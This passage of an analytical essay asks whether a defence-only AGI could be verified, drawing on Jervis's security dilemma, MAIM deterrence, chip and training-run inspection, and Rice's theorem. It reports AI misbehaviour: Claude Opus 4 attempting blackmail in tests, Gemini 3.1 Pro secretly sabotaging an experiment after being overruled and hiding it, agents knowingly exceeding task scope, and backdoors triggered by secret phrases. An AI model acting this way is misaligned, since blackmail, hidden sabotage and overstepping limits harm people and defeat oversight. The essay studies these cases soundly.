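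The researchers had blocked the peaceful alternatives and refined the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour in two Claude models. They also acknowledged that placing the affair so close to the threat may have hinted that the model should use it. They then asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this doesn't prove that the tests underestimate the danger. But it counts against the view that the models attempted blackmail only because they thought they were being tested.

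Anthropic has since reported, according to The Jerusalem Post, that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in these tests. That shows developers can train away a known failure, but it is less clear how far the improvement extends to situations they haven't thought of.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations with newer models. In one scenario, a model working as a research assistant had objected to an experiment because it would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project's leader had overruled the objection. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Only one other model interfered secretly, in one run.

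Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so its behaviour may partly be a response to an artificial situation. The researchers deliberately looked for failures, and 20 runs are too few to rank the models. Still, each of the other 11 models blocked or changed the work without permission, and told the team, in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. Openly stepping in over a moral objection may be tolerable from an AI assistant in a research laboratory, but an AI in charge of weapons that did the same would take a decision away from its operators, even if it told them at once.

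## Could rivals be convinced that a system is only defensive?

A rival state has to judge a defence-only AI that it did not train, and it has good reason to doubt the owner's claims. Its own people would suffer if it judged wrongly. States have long faced the same difficulty with ordinary weapons, and political scientists call this the security dilemma.

### Arming for defence

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that many measures that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a fleet, Britain objected that it could only be used for attack. Peaceful intentions don't solve the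 problem, because a government can't bind its successors to them.

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can arm for defence without frightening its neighbours. Peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy offensive weapons.

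Between the world wars, diplomats spent years trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought it hopeless, since a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis was less pessimistic, since a fort can keep an army out but can't cross a border. Anti-aircraft missiles are more ambiguous, because Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

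### Jervis's four cases

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even peaceful states arm like aggressors and are tempted to strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. States can often find policies that leave them all fairly safe. |
| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

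Jervis thought most of history had resembled the top right case. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, but mainly because its leaders mistakenly believed that attack had a large advantage. Trenches and machine guns in fact favoured defence, and if the leaders had known this, they would have been in the bottom right. In a crisis, governments' beliefs about AGI may likewise matter more than what it can do.

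A short-range interceptor fixed to the ground belongs in the bottom row, since anyone can see what it is for. An AGI with a rule to act only in self-defence belongs in the top row, because rivals can't see the rule. They can see a data centre, which would look the same without it. The AGI's column depends on the balance between attack and defence, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls "genuinely unsettled". In Ukraine, for instance, cheap drones have made massed attacks by armoured vehicles ruinously expensive.

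Unlike a fort, which can't be turned into a tank, an AGI could also switch quickly from defence to attack. Its owner can give the same model weights new instructions in seconds, or train them further in far less time than it takes to build a fleet, so rivals would get little warning. The owner can also copy the weights easily, and *AI and the Probability of Conflict* gives this as one reason to expect that a non-aggression pact between owners of AGI would be hard to enforce. An inspector who approves one copy learns nothing about another copy in a different building. To be useful, the inspector has to check the copy that is actually running, along with its current instructions, and keep checking.

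Even a system that everyone could verify was purely defensive might alarm a nuclear rival. Two nuclear states can deter each other because each can retaliate against an attack by destroying the other's cities. If one of them could protect its cities, it could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis therefore classed the defence of cities as offensive in this situation, and the same reasoning lay behind the American and Soviet agreements to limit anti-missile systems. An AI that shot down every incoming missile and never fired at anything else would still leave its rivals unable to deter an attack.

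### Why an aligned AGI can look hostile

Some people argue that deploying any powerful AGI is an act of aggression against everyone who doesn't control it, even if it does exactly what its developer wants. Its owner might gain centuries' worth of new technology in a few years and could then dominate other countries without using force, much as a modern state could if it appeared in the Bronze Age. The AGI would also spread its owner's values, which could threaten religions and forms of government that many people would risk their lives to protect. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey them, and an army of obedient AIs would remove that check because it can't mutiny.

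A government that races to build such a system may sincerely think it is defending itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that advocates of an American race to superintelligence want to stop adversaries from gaining a decisive military advantage first, and do not argue for expansion. A rival government can make the same case, so two states that want only to be safe can end up racing each other.

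The argument is strongest if one AGI pulls far ahead of all others within months. If many countries and companies have AGIs of similar ability, the change looks more like industrialisation, which shifted power enormously, though states did not usually bomb each other's factories to prevent it. Inventing an AGI is also different from building a robot army for it to command. But governments would have to decide how to react before they knew which of these futures they were in. A defence-only rule would not reassure them much, because it limits the owner's use of force but not the owner's economic and scientific lead.

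### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to respond to this threat by sabotaging each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They reason that a state is in danger when a rival gets close to superintelligence, because the rival may either keep control of the AI and dominate everyone or lose control of it. The state would therefore threaten to wreck the project. If every major power can do this to every other, none can expect to finish such a project, and all of them hold back. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say this situation may soon exist, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

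Sabotage would begin with covert acts, then open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds poisoning models and destroying chip supply chains to the possible steps. To make escalation less likely, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states build data centres far from cities, distinguish acceptable projects from destabilising ones, and allow AI-assisted inspections.

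For this to keep the peace, several things have to be true:

- Governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and know that their rivals believe it too.
- Each can see how close the others are.
- Each can stop a rival's project by means that work and don't lead to a general war.
- Each expects the others to carry out their threats.

Critics have attacked each of these assumptions. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists world domination by the first state to build superintelligence as MAIM's first key premise. A government that doubts this has little reason to risk a war over a data centre. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. The threshold for superintelligence is much vaguer than that for a bomb, so governments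 would find it easier to avoid acting. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. For example, satellites can photograph a new data centre but can't detect a better training method.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. Mowshowitz doubts that it would reliably delay a project even by months, and expects sabotage to become harder as AIs do more of the project's work and check that work for errors. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing a shift of this kind have sometimes started preventive wars. The superpowers spent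 decades developing procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that no comparable procedures exist for AI more advanced than people.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly notes that states can improve their ability to monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is a good answer to the objection that MAIM invents the danger, but a weaker one to Mowshowitz's doubt that states would take the threat seriously enough in time.

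A defence-only AI fits badly into such a system. It would have to refuse to take part in the sabotage, because sabotage is preventive, but one of its most natural tasks would be to protect its owner's data centres from hackers. The better it did this, the fewer options rivals would have short of a missile strike. It would therefore be destabilising even though its purpose was defensive, as the defence of cities was in the Cold War.

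### If rivals cannot verify it

An owner's promise that its AI is only defensive is very weak evidence, because an aggressor would make the same promise. A rival that saw a 20 per cent chance that the AI was secretly built for attack would have no reason to change that estimate after hearing the promise.

An inspection can lower the chance of a hidden weapon. Suppose inspectors pass 95 per cent of honest systems and catch half of dishonest ones. If 80 of 100 systems are honest, 76 honest systems would pass (80 × 0.95), along with 10 dishonest ones (20 × 0.5). A pass would therefore lower the chance of a hidden weapon from 20 per cent to only 10 in 86, or about 12 per cent. If inspectors catch 99 per cent of dishonest systems, a pass lowers it to about 0.26 per cent.

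Even that might not be enough. In the earlier illustration, a defender that only weighed harms would strike first if the probability of an attack were above about 0.1 per cent. Inspectors would have to catch roughly 99.6 per cent of dishonest systems to bring the probability below that level. Real governments are usually more cautious, since striking a nuclear power could start a war that destroys the attacker too. They are more likely to build a similar AI, hide it, and give it wider permission to act. An owner who deploys a defence-only AI that nobody else can verify may therefore face more dangerous rivals than before, even after keeping every promise about it.

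### What inspectors can check

Researchers have made the most progress on checking hardware. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Older chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

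Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units similar to those of a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. If a state deliberately hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. States might also try building on the seabed, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether this is possible at the necessary scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*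 (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on spotting rogue data centres.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the weights at intervals, records the data used in between, and gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of each saved version. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the weights. The inspectors then rerun a few stretches of training to see whether one saved version leads to the next. Neither side would want to do this on the other's computers, so they would need a cluster that both trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this method as still requiring research and development.

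A hash can also show which model is running if a device both sides trust reads the weights from the chips. Some chips already have security features that confirm what software they run, but Ansari found that these could not yet verify a training run spread over hundreds or thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. The recordings would provide raw evidence of how the owner is using the chips, but others would have to judge whether that use is allowed.

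*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. A state that cheated would have to get past all of them. States could start soon with the layers that rely on people, although nobody knows how well these would work if staff were loyal and frightened. Until researchers make substantial progress, states could probably get around the technical layers. Ansari cites an estimate that one of the key devices, a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have it.

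These proposals are better suited to monitoring the training of large models than to detecting an altered copy of a defence-only AI, which is the main problem here. Baker and colleagues consider training that uses thousands of chips for months, but retraining a finished model to drop one rule, or running a single copy, could take far fewer. One treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100 chips, which no satellite could identify. They also leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

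*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for rivals that don't trust the monitoring, in which they switch off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. That would work for a pause in AI development, but not for a state that needs its AI running to stop missiles.

### What inspectors cannot check

If all these methods worked perfectly, the inspectors would know which weights were running, on which chips, and how the developer had trained them, but not what the AI would do in a war. Nobody can yet read a model's dispositions from its weights, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Baker and colleagues point out that, for agreements in general, even firm evidence that a model has passed a required test doesn't show that the test addresses the danger that worried people.

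Rivals also have to allow for deliberate deception. An owner could train the model to behave peacefully until it received a secret phrase. If the phrase were ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^40 possibilities, far too many to try. Complete records of the training data might expose the trick. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that withstands highly capable AI, and an owner with a superintelligence could ask it to help deceive the inspectors.

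The owner has reason to limit inspections, because a rival that could test the AI freely might steal it or discover which kinds of attack it fails to recognise. Sealed devices that report only whether the AI has passed the test would reduce this risk, but both sides would have to trust them.

Checking what the AI can reach is more promising. Inspectors can count short-range interceptors and confirm that a site has no long-range missiles. A recorder on the data centre's only outside connection could show that the AI had sent nothing except orders to those interceptors. The AI would then be much more like one of Jervis's forts, whatever it was disposed to do. But the owner would have to give up using it against hackers and distant launch sites, and rivals would still worry about copies running elsewhere.

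## Can an AI design be proved benevolent?

Inspections and tests can't show how an AI would behave in every situation. A mathematical proof would cover every situation the mathematics describes, and a rival could check it without trusting the owner. But a proof needs an exact statement of what it proves, and people disagree about what an AI should be aligned with.

### What would the proof establish?

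In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished between aligning an AI with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These targets can lead to very different behaviour when, for example, the owner of a defence AI says, "Stop these attacks."

| Target | What the AI might do |
|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Stop the attacks in any way the order allows, for example by cutting off power to the attackers' whole city. |
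| **Intentions** | Stop them as the owner meant, sparing the hospitals he forgot to mention. |
| **Preferences** | Do what his past choices suggest he would like, which may be revenge. |
| **Interests** | Do what is good for him, such as arranging a truce that he would reject. |
| **Values** | Do what moral principles allow, which may mean refusing to help if he started the war. |

A benevolent AI acts for the good of people in general, so aligning it with one person's instructions or preferences isn't enough. Developers rely heavily on preferences because they can observe them. But as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. *Position* (2024) adds that people want some things that harm them and have preferences about how others behave. An AI could serve everyone's interests instead, but it would have to weigh one person's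 interests against another's. Aligning it with values requires deciding which values to use and who chooses them.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that human values are not a single, stable target. People disagree about what an AI should do, and nobody can be sure what they really want or what an action will lead to. For instance, an AI might help a drug company improve how two proteins bind, and a new virus might later turn out to depend on the same kind of binding. Values also change, and AI can change them. If people who deal with AI every day come to accept machines making more of their decisions, the AI has helped change the standard by which they judge it. This is a serious problem for a proof of benevolence, because an AI could meet its specification by changing people instead of serving them.

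Gabriel had already argued that the main task is to find fair moral principles, which people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true ones. In 2025 he and Geoff Keeling proposed aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. That is true, but agreeing on a process may be easier than agreeing on values, since people who would decide a case differently often accept the authority of the same court.

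Even a fair process wouldn't provide everything a proof needs. It would probably produce a document with vague words such as "reasonable" and "excessive", and it might produce a different document ten years later. The designer could try to prove that the AI follows today's document, which may become outdated. She could instead try to prove that it follows whatever the process produces, but then anyone who took control of the process could direct the AI.

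"Never fire unless attacked" is a much weaker requirement than benevolence. An AI can meet it without knowing what is good for anybody, and a machine that does nothing meets it. So does an AI that blackmails ministers or bankrupts a neighbouring country without firing. The rule is easier to state exactly than benevolence is, although somebody still has to define an attack. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified targets under restricted conditions, giving the example of an AI that may take only approved actions.

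To see what mathematics can establish, suppose people have agreed on the definition and an alarm signal is on during an attack and off otherwise. The specification is then that the AI never fires while the alarm is off.

### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run for ever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. Predicting whether a program will stop is called the halting problem. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that nobody can write a program that does this correctly for every program and every input.

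The proof starts by assuming that such a checker exists. A programmer could then write a program, called Contrary, that runs the checker on a copy of its own code. Contrary runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker is therefore wrong about Contrary. A programmer could write a program like Contrary for any checker, however clever, so no checker can be right about every program.

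Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but some programs are still predictable. Anyone can see that the countdown stops, for example.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what a program does. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Rice's theorem covers a program's behaviour, not its text, so a program can still be checked for whether it is more than a hundred lines long. "Never fires while the alarm is off" describes behaviour, so the theorem applies to it.

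### A puzzle that decides whether to fire

A simple example shows why a perfect checker for unprovoked firing can't exist:

1. Take any puzzle that a computer can attack by trying possible answers one after another.
2. Write a program that works through the answers and, if it finds a correct one, fires while the alarm is off.
3. This program fires unprovoked if the puzzle has a solution, and never does if it has none.
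4. A checker that could tell whether any program ever fires unprovoked could therefore tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.
5. "After how many steps does this other program stop?" is one such puzzle, since a computer can try one step, then two, then three. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a one-line program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and does something forbidden if it finds one. The conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, and nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote. He ran the program for up to a million steps, and it did nothing wrong. Until somebody settles the conjecture, nobody can say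 whether the program is safe.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same construction. Their program runs another program and, if that one stops, runs a routine that harms people. Predicting whether it will do harm therefore means predicting whether the other program stops. They assumed that a superintelligence can run any program and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They concluded that no algorithm can block every harmful program and allow every harmless one.

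The title of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper goes further than their theorem. A guard who blocks everything would contain a superintelligence perfectly, but make it useless. The theorem also doesn't rule out a guard who blocks everything harmful and some harmless things. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero.

### Catching violations and confirming compliance

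Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who must approve or reject programs written by an AI assistant, using only evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. He found that running a program for long enough can reveal that it breaks a rule beginning with "never", but can't show that it will always obey the rule, because a program that behaves well for 5,000 steps may still break it at step 5,001. A mathematical proof can clear some safe programs, including the countdown, but no reliable method can clear all of them.

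He shows this by constructing, for any reliable method, a safe program that the method can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that is valid under that method, and does something forbidden if it finds one. If the method certified the program, the program would find the certificate and do the forbidden thing, so a reliable method never certifies it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program never does anything forbidden.

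Duties are harder to certify than prohibitions. A defence-only AI should not attack in peacetime, but it should also respond when attacked. If it must eventually respond to every attack, there is no general way to confirm either compliance or violation, because a system that has responded to a hundred attacks may ignore the next, and one that hasn't responded yet may still do so.

A time limit removes this difficulty in principle. If the AI must respond within a minute, a checker can run the program for a minute and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts before the time is up. He tried eight checkers against programs written to defeat them. The one that ran each program for the full time was always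 right, and the other seven were wrong every time.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state a program can reach. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. With 300 bits, there are already more possible states than atoms in the observable universe, and a modern AI's weights take up many billions of bits.

### An AI that changes itself

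An AI that has been proved safe may still be able to rewrite its own code. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can tell in general, before such a change, whether the AI will remain safe after it.

His example doesn't quite support the conclusion. The update always destroys the desired property, so a checker that always answered "no" would be right whenever the property held beforehand. But the argument can be repaired for a rule such as "never fire". An update could leave a program alone if it never produces output, and otherwise turn it into one that fires. A program that works silently on a puzzle and then prints "done" is safe before this update. Afterwards it is safe only if it never finishes the puzzle, and no checker can determine that for every puzzle.

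Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding a second AI to supervise the first doesn't solve the problem. A supervisor much simpler than the AI will have blind spots, and one general enough to follow everything the AI does will need its own supervisor, so the top supervisor is always uncertified, however many the designer adds.

He also says a designer can avoid the theorem by checking one fixed version, allowing only a small set of approved changes, or making the AI stop after each change until someone has checked the new version. He doesn't claim that self-modifying AIs are unsafe, but he holds that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a permanent certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

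That last step is mostly a matter of definition. A language model whose weights stay the same can still handle a very wide range of subjects. An AI could also install only those updates that come with a proof of safety. The program that checks the proofs can be small, and it doesn't have to analyse everything the AI does. The AI would have to forgo some harmless improvements that it couldn't prove safe, but that seems reasonable for a machine that controls weapons.

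### A designer needs only one program

These theorems apply to methods that must judge every possible program, including programs written to defeat them. A designer needs only one program, and she can choose one that is easy to prove things about. A single safe program would refute the claim that safe AI is impossible, as Yudkowsky argued about claims that cover every possible mind.

The puzzle program shows how much difference this makes. As it stands, nobody can say whether it is safe without solving the puzzle. If the designer changes its last step from "fire" to "fire if the alarm is on", the program never fires while the alarm is off, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. The proof takes one line, because the program must check the alarm before it can fire. The designer could replace the puzzle with a superintelligence and the proof would still hold, as long as the superintelligence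 couldn't alter the check, reach the weapon another way or tamper with the alarm. Those conditions are hard to meet in the physical world, but for reasons other than Rice's theorem.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they point out that designers can start with a few components proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways proved to preserve alignment. Designers can build an unlimited number of AIs this way, each with a proof that it is aligned.

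Melo and colleagues also recommend building AIs that always stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always finishes. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs, though this would take far too long for any but the smallest networks. The guarantee of finishing disappears when the network runs in a loop, as in an agent that keeps working on a task. They propose restoring it with a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They stress that stopping doesn't make an AI aligned, but only makes it possible in principle to check whether it is.

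Their more practical proposal is to add a judge, a program that examines each output before it takes effect. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless one, so the system always satisfies the judge, whatever network is inside it. The alarm's test is a very simple judge, but a judge of benevolence would have to decide whether an action is good for people in general, and nobody knows how to write one. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

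Gumbau Mezquita answers that stopping helps only with one fixed system at a time. He argues that it is still impossible to certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, and that checking even one can take impossibly long. He compares this to chess, which has a finite number of positions, around 10^44, but too many for anyone to work through. The impossibility of certifying every configuration matters little to a designer who plans to build one machine and recheck it after every change. The time needed is a more serious problem, but it too concerns the hardest cases, which a designer can try to avoid.

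Pérez-Acle similarly concludes that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program. The Linux operating system already does something like this when users add certain small programs to its core. It accepts only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule of this kind on very small simulated machines. The rule never accepted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe ones it accepted fell from 72 to 47 per cent as the machines grew from three states to five.

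Alfonseca and colleagues think restrictions of this kind can't work for a superintelligence. Engineers can verify software that schedules trains, but a machine meant to help with epidemics and poverty needs a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a good objection to verifying the whole machine, but a weaker one to verifying only the part that connects it to its weapons, since that part can be simple even if the rest is complex.

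Verifying the whole of a present-day AI system would mean proving something about its weights, which weren't chosen to make proofs easy. Großmann lists results showing that checking even simple properties of neural networks can be extremely hard in the worst case, though he accepts that these results don't show that every network is hard to check. Still, a designer who wants a proof would do better to seek one about the software around the model than about the model itself.

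### How often the problem arises

Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs cause this kind of trouble. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and ran each for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6 per cent did the forbidden thing, usually early in the run. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones and a 16-step test missed 3 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

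He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it rarely arises in ordinary programs but always arises in programs written to defeat the checker. He also warns that the simulation doesn't estimate how real AI agents behave. A random list of two dozen instructions has no goals and nothing to gain by waiting, whereas an AI may be able to work out that it is being tested. A state could also write a program to defeat the checker, for example by training its AI to attack when it hears a secret phrase. The simulation therefore reassures a designer about her own mistakes more than it reassures a rival about the designer's intentions.

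### Is every design unsafe?

Yampolskiy goes further than the theorems in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concluding that the problem of controlling AI can't be solved and that people can hope only for safer AI, never completely safe AI. He found no proof that the problem is solvable, and notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before investing in it. He also complains, with some justice, that the optimists mostly offer personal opinions. One of them, Baumann, estimated about an 80 per cent chance of aligning AI with its operators' goals in a narrow sense.

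Something may be possible even if nobody has proved that it is. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks that early failures to solve such a problem are little evidence of how hard it is. Yampolskiy also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. A defence-only AI could be anywhere between these two in how hard it is to verify and control.

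According to Yudkowsky, an impossibility proof would have to show either that an AI can't rewrite itself many times while keeping the total chance of losing its goals low, or that programmers can't reliably tie its decisions to the results they want as its picture of the world changes. None of the theorems above shows either, because they rule out perfect checkers and Yudkowsky's conditions allow a small chance of failure.

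Keeping the total chance of corrupted goals small is still demanding. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption in 1,000 rewrites is about 63 per cent. But if the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with every rewrite, the total never exceeds 1 in 500, however many rewrites there are. The AI would have to become more reliable at preserving its goals as it became more capable. This may not be achievable, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

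Yampolskiy's best argument is that partial safety isn't enough if one failure could kill everyone. This is a reason to demand a very low risk, and perhaps not to build the machine at all, but it doesn't show that no safe design exists.

### Would reason make an AI moral?

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hoped for a guarantee that wouldn't depend on the designer at all. No AGI will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is, because mathematicians have proved that this is impossible. Kornai wanted to bind AGIs to morality in the same way, using an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. In outline, it runs as follows:

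1. I act for a purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
3. I must therefore claim a right to my freedom and well-being.
4. Every other agent can claim the same right for the same reason.
5. I must therefore respect the freedom and well-being of all agents.

An AGI that accepted this wouldn't necessarily be benevolent, but it would have a reason not to enslave or exterminate people. Kornai made the guarantee conditional on turning Gewirth's book-length argument into a formal proof. In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller spelled out the premises of a version of the argument and checked it by computer. This shows that the conclusion follows from those premises, but an AGI might not accept them. The most doubtful step is the one from needing something to claiming a right to it. A burglar, for example, needs darkness but has no right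 to it.

Even a flawless proof that violating others' rights is self-contradictory wouldn't make it impossible for an AGI to violate them. People violate each other's rights every day, whereas nobody can square the circle, even if they don't believe the theorem that rules it out. Kornai admits that the pain of self-contradiction is relatively mild. He also worries that an AGI might not recognise people as agents, much as people once thought of goldfish as little more than automata. He suggests proving a further theorem, that AGIs that respect rights will outcompete those that don't, but he calls his ideas about it speculative. A defence-only AI would need a firmer guarantee from the start.

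Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that an AI with a benevolent goal couldn't interpret it in a monstrous way. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligence told to make people happy might rewire their brains and keep them in jars. He reasoned that an AI clever enough to do this against everyone's resistance would also be clever enough to know that its reasoning can go wrong, so it would treat its programmers' protests as evidence of a mistake. To go ahead anyway, it would have to regard its conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself. Loosemore expected such an AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

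Yudkowsky answers, in a passage Loosemore quotes, that an AI runs the code it has, not the code its programmers meant to write. If they add an instruction to satisfy the programmers, the AI might satisfy them by rewiring their brains too. Loosemore replies that an AI that has to consult people before acting can't rewire them first. That reply is fair if the AI treats consultation as a constraint, but not if it weighs consultation against its other goals.

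Loosemore was right to doubt that AIs would reason rigidly from a single written goal, and to expect better results from systems that weigh many loose considerations at once. Today's language models are closer to this, and they can easily tell that a person who asks for happiness doesn't want to live in a jar. It now seems less plausible that a highly intelligent machine would fail to understand a simple request.

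But an AI can understand what people want and do something else. Großmann describes a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents recognised that the attack was unintended and took part anyway. One of them noted that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but decided to continue because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. It made an excuse, as a person might, without misreading its instructions or claiming to be infallible. Loosemore's own examples of minds that weigh many considerations at once were the seven billion people then alive, yet people want defensive weapons to protect themselves from other people.

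## How strong a guarantee can be had in practice?

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all possible programs, but a designer can still try to prove properties of the one program she plans to build. If she can't, she can use weaker assurance, as engineers do with bridges and aircraft.

### Three grades of assurance

Suppose a government wants to assure a neighbouring state that its defence-only AI won't fire unless somebody attacks. Its strongest assurance would be a proof that the AI never fires while the attack alarm is off. The proof would cover every input, including untried ones, but it would apply only to a mathematical description of the computer, the alarm and the weapon.

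She might instead offer a bound on the probability of failure, such as "at most one wrong shot in a million decisions". She could work this out from the failure rates of the parts or from a long series of trials. The neighbour would then have to accept that the parts fail independently, or that real crises will resemble the trials.

Otherwise she can rely only on expert judgement based on tests. Experts put the AI through simulated crises, look at how she trained it, and conclude that an unprovoked attack is unlikely. Other experts could study the same results and disagree, and neither group could settle the matter by calculation. Nearly everything people know about how today's most capable AI systems behave rests on this kind of judgement.

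Even a proof that the AI follows its rule wouldn't show that the rule is the right one. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people, distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. If a rival's naval exercise sets off the alarm, an AI proven to follow its rule may still fire on the exercise without breaking that rule.

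### A world model, a specification and a verifier

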